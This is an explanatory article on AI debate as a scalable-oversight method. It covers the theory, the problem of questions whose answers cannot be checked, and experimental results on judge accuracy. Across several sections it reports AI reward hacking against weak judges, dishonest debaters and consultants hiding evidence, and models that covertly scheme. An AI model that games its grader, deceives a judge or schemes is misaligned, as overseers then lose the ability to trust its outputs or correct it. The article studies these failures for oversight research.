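# AI debate on questions whose answers cannot be checked

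## How AI debate works and where it relies on checking

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer or grade. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI system, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Both systems learn from the verdict, which is used as their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has become one of the main approaches in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

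### Rewarding work that the supervisor cannot judge

Much of a language model's training uses rewards. The model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring is easy when a program can test the model's code or compare a numerical answer with the correct one. For most other work, developers rely on ratings by people (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or by another AI model.

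Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much a human can do. A person can label a photograph, so a system can learn that task by imitating people. A person may be unable to steer a robot with strange controls through a backflip, but can see whether the robot did one, so the system can learn from the person's rewards. In the third kind of task, the answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice, and both imitation and reward fail.

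*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that receives a research question in quantitative social science, perhaps with some data, and returns a paper and its code. The agent makes many decisions that could plausibly have gone otherwise. It also has to follow unwritten rules, such as the rule against computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then building the analysis around the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge the whole output directly.

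A supervisor who rewards such papers for looking sound will get papers that look sound but may not be. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to exploit the systematic errors of whoever scores it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) produced reward hacking on mathematics problems, where a model trained against a weaker AI judge collected more and more reward while its answers got worse.

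A second AI system could help by looking for flaws, but the supervisor may be no better at judging an alleged flaw than at judging the original answer. The allegation therefore needs a response, that response needs one too, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by following this regress to its end.

### The game and its central claim

In its simplest form the game goes as follows.

1. Both agents receive a question.
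2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each agent tries only to maximise its own probability of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the agent who said the most useful true thing. Nobody assigns sides in this version, so no agent has to defend a falsehood. Many later experimenters assign sides to ensure that one debater argues for the wrong answer.

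The reward can be split between the players. In the version that Kenton and colleagues trained, one player writes a solution, the other criticises it, and the AI judge gives its verdict eight times. Each player's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour, so if six of the eight favour the solution, its writer receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the method can run on questions where nobody has one.

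Usually a single model argues both sides and improves by competing against itself, as Go programs have done. Once the model is trained, users can skip the debate and ask it for the answer. To save human time, Irving and colleagues also suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates.

Debate is useful only if winning and telling the truth go together. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, a liar loses to a competent opponent and training favours honesty. Their stronger hope is that both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

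They do not claim to have proved this for human judges. They write that whether lying is harder than refuting a lie in any particular setting is an empirical question. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence since then as mixed, and its own experiment supports the claim in its title.

How well debate works also depends a good deal on how often the judge is wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical model in which the debaters must learn what counts as a correct answer from the judge's verdicts alone. It constructs problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels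 themselves, *k* wrong labels add about *k* mistakes plus some smaller terms. These results are worst cases built for a proof, not measurements of actual people, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will make few mistakes just because the judge training it does.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues explain the game with the question of where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. A judge who hears only this cannot tell whether a better destination exists. The other agent, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge begins to favour Bob. Alice replies that the traveller cannot go to Bali because their passport will not arrive in time, which the judge had not considered. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bob wins.

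The judge may feel sure after Bob's first answer, then sure of the opposite after the next move. So the debate continues until an agent gives up, even if the judge feels ready to decide earlier.

A full comparison of the two places would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and this exchange follows only one branch. That branch is evidence about the rest of the tree because skilled opponents chose it. If Alice had known a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) retells the example with more branches. On one of them, which Bali also wins, Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers heat to cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points out that it is January. A single branch is weaker evidence about the tree if the debaters are bad at foreseeing which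 arguments will win.

The rules are stricter than those of ordinary conversation, to keep the debate on one branch. If Alice had responded to Bali by changing her answer from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won immediately, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska.

Irving and colleagues support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Replace the judge with a fast, simple program *H* that outputs yes or no. On its own, *H* can settle only easy questions, written *H*(*q*). If Alice may supply a statement *x*, the rule becomes

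∃*x*. *H*(*q*, *x*)

so that the answer is yes when some statement exists that *H* accepts. This covers every problem whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Give Bob a reply *y*, and the rule becomes

∃*x* ∀*y*. *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

which holds when Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn extends the formula. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question (as some fixed power of it), perfect players can settle anything in the class PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Perfect play in Go with a turn limit is one of them. The judge has not become any cleverer along the way. But *H* is still there at the end of the longest formula, and the proof takes for granted that *H* never errs. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies only.

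### Consultancy and judge accuracy

To learn whether the opponent helps, experimenters need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. In that paper's version, the judge sees two candidate answers, and the expert has a 50% chance of arguing for the correct one. In the vacation example, the judge would see both destinations but hear only from Alice, and nobody would mention the expedited service.

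Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, where a person also rates one system whose claims they cannot test. Consultancy also resembles everyday use of a model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the consultancy judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) adds a simpler baseline, direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without AI help.

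The choice of baseline can make debate look better than it is. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that consultancy can look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. Their consultant instead defends its own answer.

Experimenters mostly report judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the verdict matches the correct answer. A different measure, the win rate, is the share of debates that a given debater wins. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it for the first debater over *N* questions as

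ω₁ = (1/*N*) Σ 𝟙{*J*(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ₁*, *aᵢ₂*) = *aᵢ₁*}

where *J* is the judge's choice between the two answers to question *qᵢ*, and each term counts 1 if the judge chooses the first debater's answer and 0 if not. They also swap the sides and take the average, because some answers are easier to defend than others.

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an answer key, a set of correct answers that the experimenters hold and the judge does not see. Nobody has one for the vacation question. An experimenter could use the verdicts from many such debates to compute Bob's win rate against Alice, but could not tell how often the judge was right to prefer him.

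### Giving the judge something to check

Debaters usually know things that the judge does not, so a dishonest debater could make things up. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. Each debater may write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of extracts from the story. The interface highlights the extracts in yellow, so the judge knows they are word for word. Khan and colleagues give AI debaters a similar tool. Software marks each quotation as verified if it matches the text and unverified if it does not, and the judge is told to trust only the verified ones.

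Verified quotation establishes that the quoted words are in the source. The judge still has to assess whether they support the debater's point. In the vacation debate, Bob might quote the passport office's published processing times, and the judge would have to decide whether two weeks is soon enough.

A check can constrain debaters even if nobody carries it out. In a game that Irving and colleagues built for human players, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel. A single pixel shows almost nothing about the picture. But if Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it is not, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it covered effectively concedes the point. The risk of exposure therefore restrains every claim about the picture, even though the judge sees at most two pixels.

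The other protection is zoom-in, which narrows a large dispute to one small claim on which the debaters still disagree, and the judge decides that claim directly. The vacation debate in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a post that accompanied the paper, starts with the merits of two destinations and ends with how long it takes to get a passport. Li and colleagues give a more exact description of the procedure. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one to contest, and they repeat this on the contested sub-claim until a person can evaluate what remains. With the same kind of narrowing, a judge who can do little more than add, subtract and check whether one number is prime could settle how many primes lie below an enormous bound.

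Neither protection helps much if the judge does not use it. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved verdicts only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's speech as a claim to verify. Other judges summarised the speech as if it were testimony and gained nothing from it.

### The coin that nobody reveals

A judge in doubt about expedited passports could look up the processing time. Irving and colleagues say explicitly that debate needs some check of this kind. When a question involves more material than a judge can take in, such as a vast photograph of the sky, they let the debaters reveal small parts of it, but they say this works only if the revealed part cannot be a lie. As an example, they note that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

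Suppose Alice and Bob debate how a coin landed. Alice says heads, Bob says tails, and each claims to have looked. One answer is correct, and both debaters may have seen the result, but neither can show the judge anything that a liar could not show just as easily. They have no text to quote, and they cannot narrow the dispute further because "it landed heads" is already as small as the disputed claim can get. The judge can still return a verdict, and the debaters still receive rewards of *r* and 1 − *r*, so training continues and rewards whatever made one unsupported assertion sound better than the other.

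Many of the questions for which people want debate have answers that largely cannot be checked. They may involve a forecast, the effects of a policy several decades on, how much one value should yield to another, or an expert's sense of which research direction is promising. In their work on reward hacking, Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and trade-offs between subjective values among the tasks that most need a method like debate, because no correct labels exist to train on. Such disputes do have checkable parts. Someone can look up the past figures a forecaster cites, and even whether Bali would be more enjoyable depends partly on the temperature in January. It is unclear how much verified quotation, citation and zoom-in can still help a judge once those parts run out, and how much anyone can learn about this from experiments in which the experimenters already knew the answers.

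## Four ways a question can lack a checkable answer

In the coin debate, Alice or Bob has looked at the coin and knows how it landed. The judge would know too if one of them moved a hand. Other questions lack a checkable answer for different reasons, which a few changes to the coin example can illustrate.

1. A hidden answer is one that somebody knows but the judge does not, like the coin under Alice's hand.
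2. A pending answer is one that nobody knows yet but people will learn later, such as how a coin will land tomorrow.
3. An answer is out of reach if it exists but nobody will learn it in time, or at a cost they would accept. A coin that fell off a ship is lying one way up on the seabed.
4. A question involves a disputed fact if people disagree about whether it has any answer beyond what they would endorse on reflection. Which of two coins is more beautiful may be a question like this.

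### What is missing in each case

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of debate that keeps the truth of an answer apart from the judge's means of finding it out. The model has a set of possible worlds, and the debaters see which world *w* is the real one. A function

τ(*q*, *a*, *w*) ≥ 0

measures how far the answer *a* to question *q* deviates from the truth in that world, and equals 0 for a correct answer. The model also has a set ℰ of experiments, each of which would tell the judge something about which world is real. The judge gets the result of one experiment after the arguments end. If the debaters' best strategies only ever produce answers with τ = 0, Kovařík and Carey call the debate truth-promoting.

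In these terms, τ is the ground truth and ℰ is what makes it checkable. With a hidden answer, τ exists and the debaters know the real world, but the judge has to rely on what ℰ contains. The coin that nobody reveals is a hidden answer with an empty ℰ. In the simplest version of the model, the judge can test any single claim a debater makes. The risk of exposure deters lying, as it does in the pixel game, so Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their analysis of that version.

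When an answer is pending, even an honest debater has only an estimate to defend, because nobody can see tomorrow's toss. The standard version of the model doesn't allow for this, though Kovařík and Carey list debaters with imperfect information among its natural extensions. An experiment would settle the question, but the judge has to wait for it. When an answer is out of reach, the true answer τ still exists, but no experiment in ℰ gets close to it, or the only ones that do would take too many resources to run. Another extension they list covers experiments with dangerous side effects.

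For a disputed fact, people disagree about whether a single τ exists. Some think it does, even if nobody knows its values. Others think there is no such function, or a different one for each person. Kovařík and Carey assume τ from the start. For the question of which restaurant to visit, they suggest that τ could measure how dissatisfied the diner would be at each one. This turns a matter of taste into a fact about one person. That is much harder when the answer affects millions of people who want different things.

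### Time, cost and distance

A question can move from one case to another. A pending answer becomes checkable once the date has passed. How long is too long to wait depends on who needs the answer. A developer who wants to train a model this month cannot use an outcome that won't be known until 2060, although a historian will be able to check it later.

Some answers are too dangerous to check, even when we know how to find them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes tasks that are unsafe to verify, where more direct feedback tends to be less safe. The most direct test is to carry out the whole plan and measure what happens. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses an advanced AI system whose developers want to know whether it would take harmful actions. They can't safely put it where it could do serious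 harm and watch what it does.

Some answers can never be checked, but that alone is no reason to doubt that they exist. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, discussed the example of stars that can no longer be observed. Nobody can check that such a star still exists, yet few people would conclude that there is no fact about it. The commenter argued that evidence can make a claim like this more or less likely even if no possible evidence could prove it. A debater could therefore still give the judge useful evidence, such as what astronomers have learned from the stars they can see.

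### An expensive truth or no truth

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau, Irving and a colleague, 2025) considered how developers might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a forum discussion of the paper that year, Martín Soto, a technical adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, which produced it, separated two kinds of difficult question. In one, "there is a ground truth but it's expensive to compute". In the other, "there is literally no ground truth", and people can only deliberate, weighing their philosophical intuitions against each other to discover what they want to do.

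Hidden, pending and out-of-reach answers are all "expensive truths", which exist but are hard to check. Some, such as facts about a star nobody can ever observe, are impossible to check. Soto agreed that expensive truths can be a problem for debate. He expected them to cause trouble sooner on technical topics than in philosophy, and hoped for remedies that would work on any subject. But he said that ethics, decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose) and some other parts of philosophy have no ground truth.

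That placement is contested, since Dai, in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, writes about decision theory as a subject with better and worse answers. He says that updateless decision theory, on which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation, still seems better to him than any other specific approach he knows, though it has open problems and someone may find a better theory. Soto had been answering Dai's worry that debate would inherit the difficulties of philosophy, whose conclusions tend to depend on the path the reasoning takes.

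These remarks don't refute Soto, since "better" might only mean better by Dai's own standards. Dai also doesn't confidently oppose Soto on ethics. When someone asked him about the orthogonality thesis, roughly the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, he replied that he was very uncertain and pointed to an essay on six plausible positions in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. A comment under the forum post *Reminder* calls metaethics a central problem for AI alignment, but lists decision theory among relatively technical problems whose solutions people can largely see in outline. If that is right, ethics and decision theory may not belong in the same group.

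Ethics might have a ground truth even if there are no moral facts independent of people. Suppose a moral answer is correct when people would endorse it after long and careful reflection. Then there is a truth, but it would take a lot of time and effort to find, because nobody has finished the reflection. A moral question has no ground truth only if there is nothing to discover, or if different people would reach different answers after reflection and no further fact could settle which is right. Soto shared the worry that people could squander most of the value of the future by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation, though he considered this a separate problem from getting debate to work. So he thinks some ways of deliberating are worse than others, even where he sees no ground truth for them to reach.

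### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Bowkis and colleagues consider the difficulty from the grader's point of view. They discuss plans to have AI agents do alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. These agents could produce safety assessments that are convincing but badly wrong, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research.

The paper places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment, has clear evaluation criteria. People can verify success, and experts reliably agree on correct answers. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so it is harder to specify what makes an output good, and reasonable experts may disagree. A task is hard to supervise when human judgment of the output is systematically flawed.

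A task can be fuzzy without being hard to supervise. Recognising a bus in a picture is fuzzy because it is difficult to specify exactly which arrangements of pixels count as a bus, but almost anyone can judge correctly whether a picture contains one. Bowkis and colleagues say much the same about writing, where people can give a model a reliable training signal without a precise standard for good prose. Deciding what a research paper implies is also fuzzy, and a reviewer can easily get it wrong without finding out. Bowkis and colleagues use "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks, but the errors they list in current models include mathematical proofs that are compelling but false, so reviewers may struggle with crisp tasks too.

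Systematic error is worse than a high rate of random error. If eleven reviewers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven fall for the same kind of bad argument, adding more reviewers won't help, and training a model on their approval encourages reward hacking.

Agreement among experts also does not show that a task is easy to supervise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. They abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Bowkis and colleagues observe that this kind of correction works well in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in fields such as psychology.

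These terms don't determine which of the four cases a question falls into. How tomorrow's coin toss will land is a crisp question, for example, but its answer is still pending. The definition of a hard-to-supervise task also runs into difficulty when people dispute whether a question has a right answer. Calling human judgment of moral answers systematically flawed assumes that there are right answers, or at least answers that people would endorse on reflection. Someone who thinks there are no such answers can call a moral question fuzzy, but it makes little sense for them to call it hard to supervise.

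### A bill, a war, an experiment and a promise

"Will this bill pass by June?" is a pending question, and it is precise if the debaters agree beforehand whether "pass" means one chamber or both. Part of the answer may already exist but be hidden, because party leaders sometimes know how their members intend to vote and won't say.

"Would the war have been avoided?" can't be answered until the question specifies what would have been different, such as the two governments signing a treaty that spring. Even then, archives may show what each government feared and ordered, but nobody can rerun the year with the treaty in place. The question may also have no definite yes or no answer. If peace would have depended on whether a nervous sentry fired, perhaps the most anyone could truly say is that the treaty would have made war less likely. The debaters could also disagree about what else would have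 had to be different for the governments to sign, and each could assume the changes that favor their side.

The question "Is this experiment relevant to whether a model schemes?" is close to an example from Bowkis and colleagues. They say an AI agent schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers run an experiment on a model organism, which is a model deliberately given a flaw in order to study it. A judge must then decide how much the result matters for a different, more capable agent. That agent either schemes or doesn't, but researchers may be unable to establish which because the direct test is too dangerous.

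One way to make relevance precise is to compare how probable the result *E* would be if the agent schemes (*S*) and if it does not:

*P*(*E* | *S*) / *P*(*E* | not *S*)

A ratio of 1 means that the result is irrelevant. Suppose the judge starts with a 10% probability that the agent schemes. A ratio of 4 would raise this to about 31%. A second expert might think the model organism has so little in common with the agent that the ratio is only 1.1, which would raise the probability to about 11%. Researchers could estimate the ratio by counting if they had a long record of agents whose scheming later came to light, but they don't. The judgment is fuzzy and probably hard to supervise. It may also be partly a disputed fact, if two people with different but reasonable background assumptions can both be right about the ratio.

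Some expert judgments are easier. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is relatively optimistic about evaluating empirical alignment research, because much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks some other forms of alignment research might be especially hard to evaluate. A reviewer may be able to tell whether researchers ran the model-organism experiment properly and still be a poor judge of what the result implies about an untested agent.

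Philosophers dispute whether moral questions such as "May one break a promise to prevent a larger harm?" have a correct answer. In this general form, there is almost nothing to look up. A particular case has factual parts, such as what the person promised, how bad the harm would be and whether they could prevent it some other way. But two people might agree on all of these and still disagree about what to do, and philosophers dispute whether one of them must then be mistaken. Not every such question is contentious. Nearly everyone would miss a lunch appointment to save a life, whatever they think about metaethics.

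### Which immigration policy is better?

Kovařík and Carey compare debating which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial with debating how to solve a system of equations, which restaurant to choose, and how to play Go. In algebra and Go, it is easy to tell who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. They warn that in debates about restaurants and immigration, misleading arguments may allow a compelling lie to defeat the correct answer.

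The immigration question has a factual part and an evaluative part. The factual part, what each policy would do, falls under three of the four cases. Economists may already have measured how an earlier policy affected wages, but that answer is hidden if the judge hasn't seen their work. The number of people who will apply next year is pending. How much better off residents would be in thirty years under one policy than under the other is out of reach, because the country can't follow both policies over the same period.

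The evaluative part concerns how much each effect matters. People disagree about how to weigh a migrant's gain against a low-paid resident's loss, or prosperity against a community's wish to change slowly. Suppose that policy A brings migrants a benefit of 10 and costs low-paid residents 2, while policy B brings each group a benefit of 1. Give residents a weight of 1 and migrants a weight of *v*. Policy A is better when

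10*v* − 2 > *v* + 1

or in other words when *v* is more than 1/3. A debater who counts migrants and residents equally will choose A, and one who sets *v* at 0.2 will choose B, although both accept all four figures. Better wage data could correct the figures but wouldn't tell anyone what *v* should be.

Sometimes a dispute that sounds like a clash of values rests on a factual mistake, and correcting the mistake makes the evaluative part unnecessary. If a new study corrected a mistake about wages and showed that policy A would benefit low-paid residents by 1.5 instead of harming them by 2, A would be better for both groups and the value of *v* would no longer matter.

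Facts and values are rarely so easy to separate in real disputes. Someone has to choose which groups and effects to include in the calculation, and that choice depends on what they think is important. Words such as "burden" and "integration" both describe and evaluate. A debater who is losing on either the figures or fairness can switch to the other, so the judge has to keep track of which part of the question each argument is about.

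## Why debate is tested on questions with a hidden answer key

Researchers have tested debate almost entirely on questions with an answer key because they need one to measure the judge's accuracy. If a judge reads a debate about which immigration policy is better and picks one, nobody can mark the verdict right or wrong. Researchers also chose questions whose answers they could hide from the judge, because early AI models were worse than people at most tasks and the debaters needed some other advantage over the judge.

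### Why a win rate is not enough

Nobody can tell from a debater's win rate how accurate the judge is. Suppose that Alice and Bob debate 100 questions, always on opposite sides, and the judge chooses Alice in 70 of them, giving her a win rate of 70%. If Alice was right in all 100 debates, the judge's accuracy was 70%, and if she was wrong in all of them, it was 30%. The accuracy was 100% if she was right in exactly the 70 debates she won, and 0% if she was wrong in exactly those 70.

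Win rates can still show which debater is more persuasive. Khan and colleagues used them to rate debaters on the Elo scale, familiar from chess. They looked for the ratings *E₁* and *E₂* that best fit

ω̄₁ = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E₂* − *E₁*)/400))

where ω̄₁ is the first debater's win rate, averaged over both assignments of sides. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. The calculation uses only verdicts, so developers could rate debaters on questions that nobody can answer. But Khan and colleagues also wanted to know whether a debater wins more easily when it is right. They gave each model one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones, and for that they needed an answer key. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which takes its questions from the same reading test, also reports win rates and judge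 accuracy separately.

An answer key matters even more in training, where it can reveal reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues write that they chose competition mathematics for their 2026 work on reward hacking largely because they could withhold the correct answers and use them to measure how well debate worked. Without those answers, they would have seen rewards rise without knowing that accuracy was falling or when to stop training.

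### Debaters who know more than the judge

Few AI systems in 2018 could think better than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see and limiting how much of it they can pass on. As they put it, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Researchers now call this gap in knowledge "information asymmetry". The experiments from 2018 to 2024 no longer show what current AI models can do, but most later experimenters have borrowed from their designs.

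Irving and colleagues' own experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. Two debaters then saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. When they reached the pixel limit, the judge chose whichever of the two digits it rated as more likely.

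The honest debater won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies about an image, and the honest debater had to beat all nine, so these win rates aren't just due to the judge choosing between two digits instead of ten. When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

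The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. They also could not reveal blank parts of the image, which probably explains why the liar was most successful at passing digits off as an 8 or a 9. A 5 looks like an 8 with a gap in it, and the honest debater could not show the gap. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could believe that debate works for simple questions about images and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

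Later experimenters replaced the image with a text, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages that the debaters can read but the judge cannot. As Kenton and colleagues recount, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one and two turns between people in 2022, and neither made judges significantly more accurate. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In their consultancies, many of the judge's errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can point to the passage that a consultant would have left out.

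AI debaters did better in 2024. Khan and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories and had each debater generate 16 versions of an argument, from which another model picked the most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds. Their results, as the percentage of questions that the judge answered correctly, were:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
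| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered much of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing it. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters who were more persuasive overall. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate. These results fit the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when an opponent can quote the text that exposes the lie.

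Khan and colleagues selected their debaters' arguments but did not train the debaters through debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that such training also improved judges' accuracy, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant increase. The paper again used questions from QuALITY.

### Taking the hidden text away

A debater with a text the judge cannot see can pass on its advantage by quoting the right passage. If the debater is instead better at reasoning, the judge may see the same material and still not follow the argument. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with 128 questions from each. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, everyone had the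 same material, so the debaters' only possible advantage was that they were more capable models than most of the judges.

Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, though Kenton and colleagues considered consultancy a weak baseline. They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped when the article was hidden from the judge, but less than giving the judge the article would have. When there was no hidden article, debate had a small advantage or none.

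The AI models were also allowed to choose which answer to defend. A lone consultant was equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on the judge's verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. When the model faced an opponent, the judge was slightly less accurate if the model's choice was right but much more accurate if it was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues had two reasons to remain optimistic. They had not trained the debaters, and they suspected that the judges were bad at judging debates because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly. But the result made it harder to generalise from QuALITY, where much of debate's benefit may have come from getting hidden evidence to the judge. Debate can't help in this way when the debaters have no decisive evidence to pass on.

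### Controversial topics with known answers

Debates about a public controversy look more like the ones that people would want AI systems to hold. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19. One was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacterial and viral aerosols than surgical masks. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. Each judged a number of claims, before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one. The models received relevant sources and cited them. The researchers recorded 448 sessions of each type, with these changes in accuracy:

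| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Mainstream judges scored 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Less than half of this gap came from debate improving their judgments, and the rest came from consultancy making them considerably worse. Mainstream judges who began with the correct answer kept it only 39.5% of the time when the consultant argued against it. Among sceptical judges, the gap was 4.7 points and was not statistically significant.

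Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic, but not by much in absolute terms. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) chose topics that few people know much about. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers recruited roughly as many people whose general beliefs about a topic were right as people whose beliefs were wrong, and each person judged only one debate.

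The study included 507 human decisions across five conditions. The main result comes from only one of these, in which people chose between the two statements before and after reading a debate about them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). Accuracy did not improve with consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore seems to have helped, but the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so more than half of its improvement only brought it up to chance.

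Another condition tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question. For example, people might read a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit transferred, mainly because accuracy after the debate was so close to that in the basic condition. But the 58.4% figure did not differ significantly from chance (*p* = 1.0 after correcting for the number of tests), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 49% to 67%, so the data are compatible with substantial transfer or almost none.

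When the researchers reanalysed the verdicts as group votes weighted by each person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole sample.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate is most useful when it gives judges information they lack, and less useful when it has to change what they already believe.

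### Code, puzzles and mathematics

Elasky and colleagues tried debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. All three had access to the same material. The researchers scored the judges on macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

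Debate improved this score over consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points, though one of these gains fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. For the other two pairs, the changes were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. Most of the benefit came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. This is especially useful in training, where approving a mistake trains the model to make more like it. A single critique helped as much as one followed by rebuttals.

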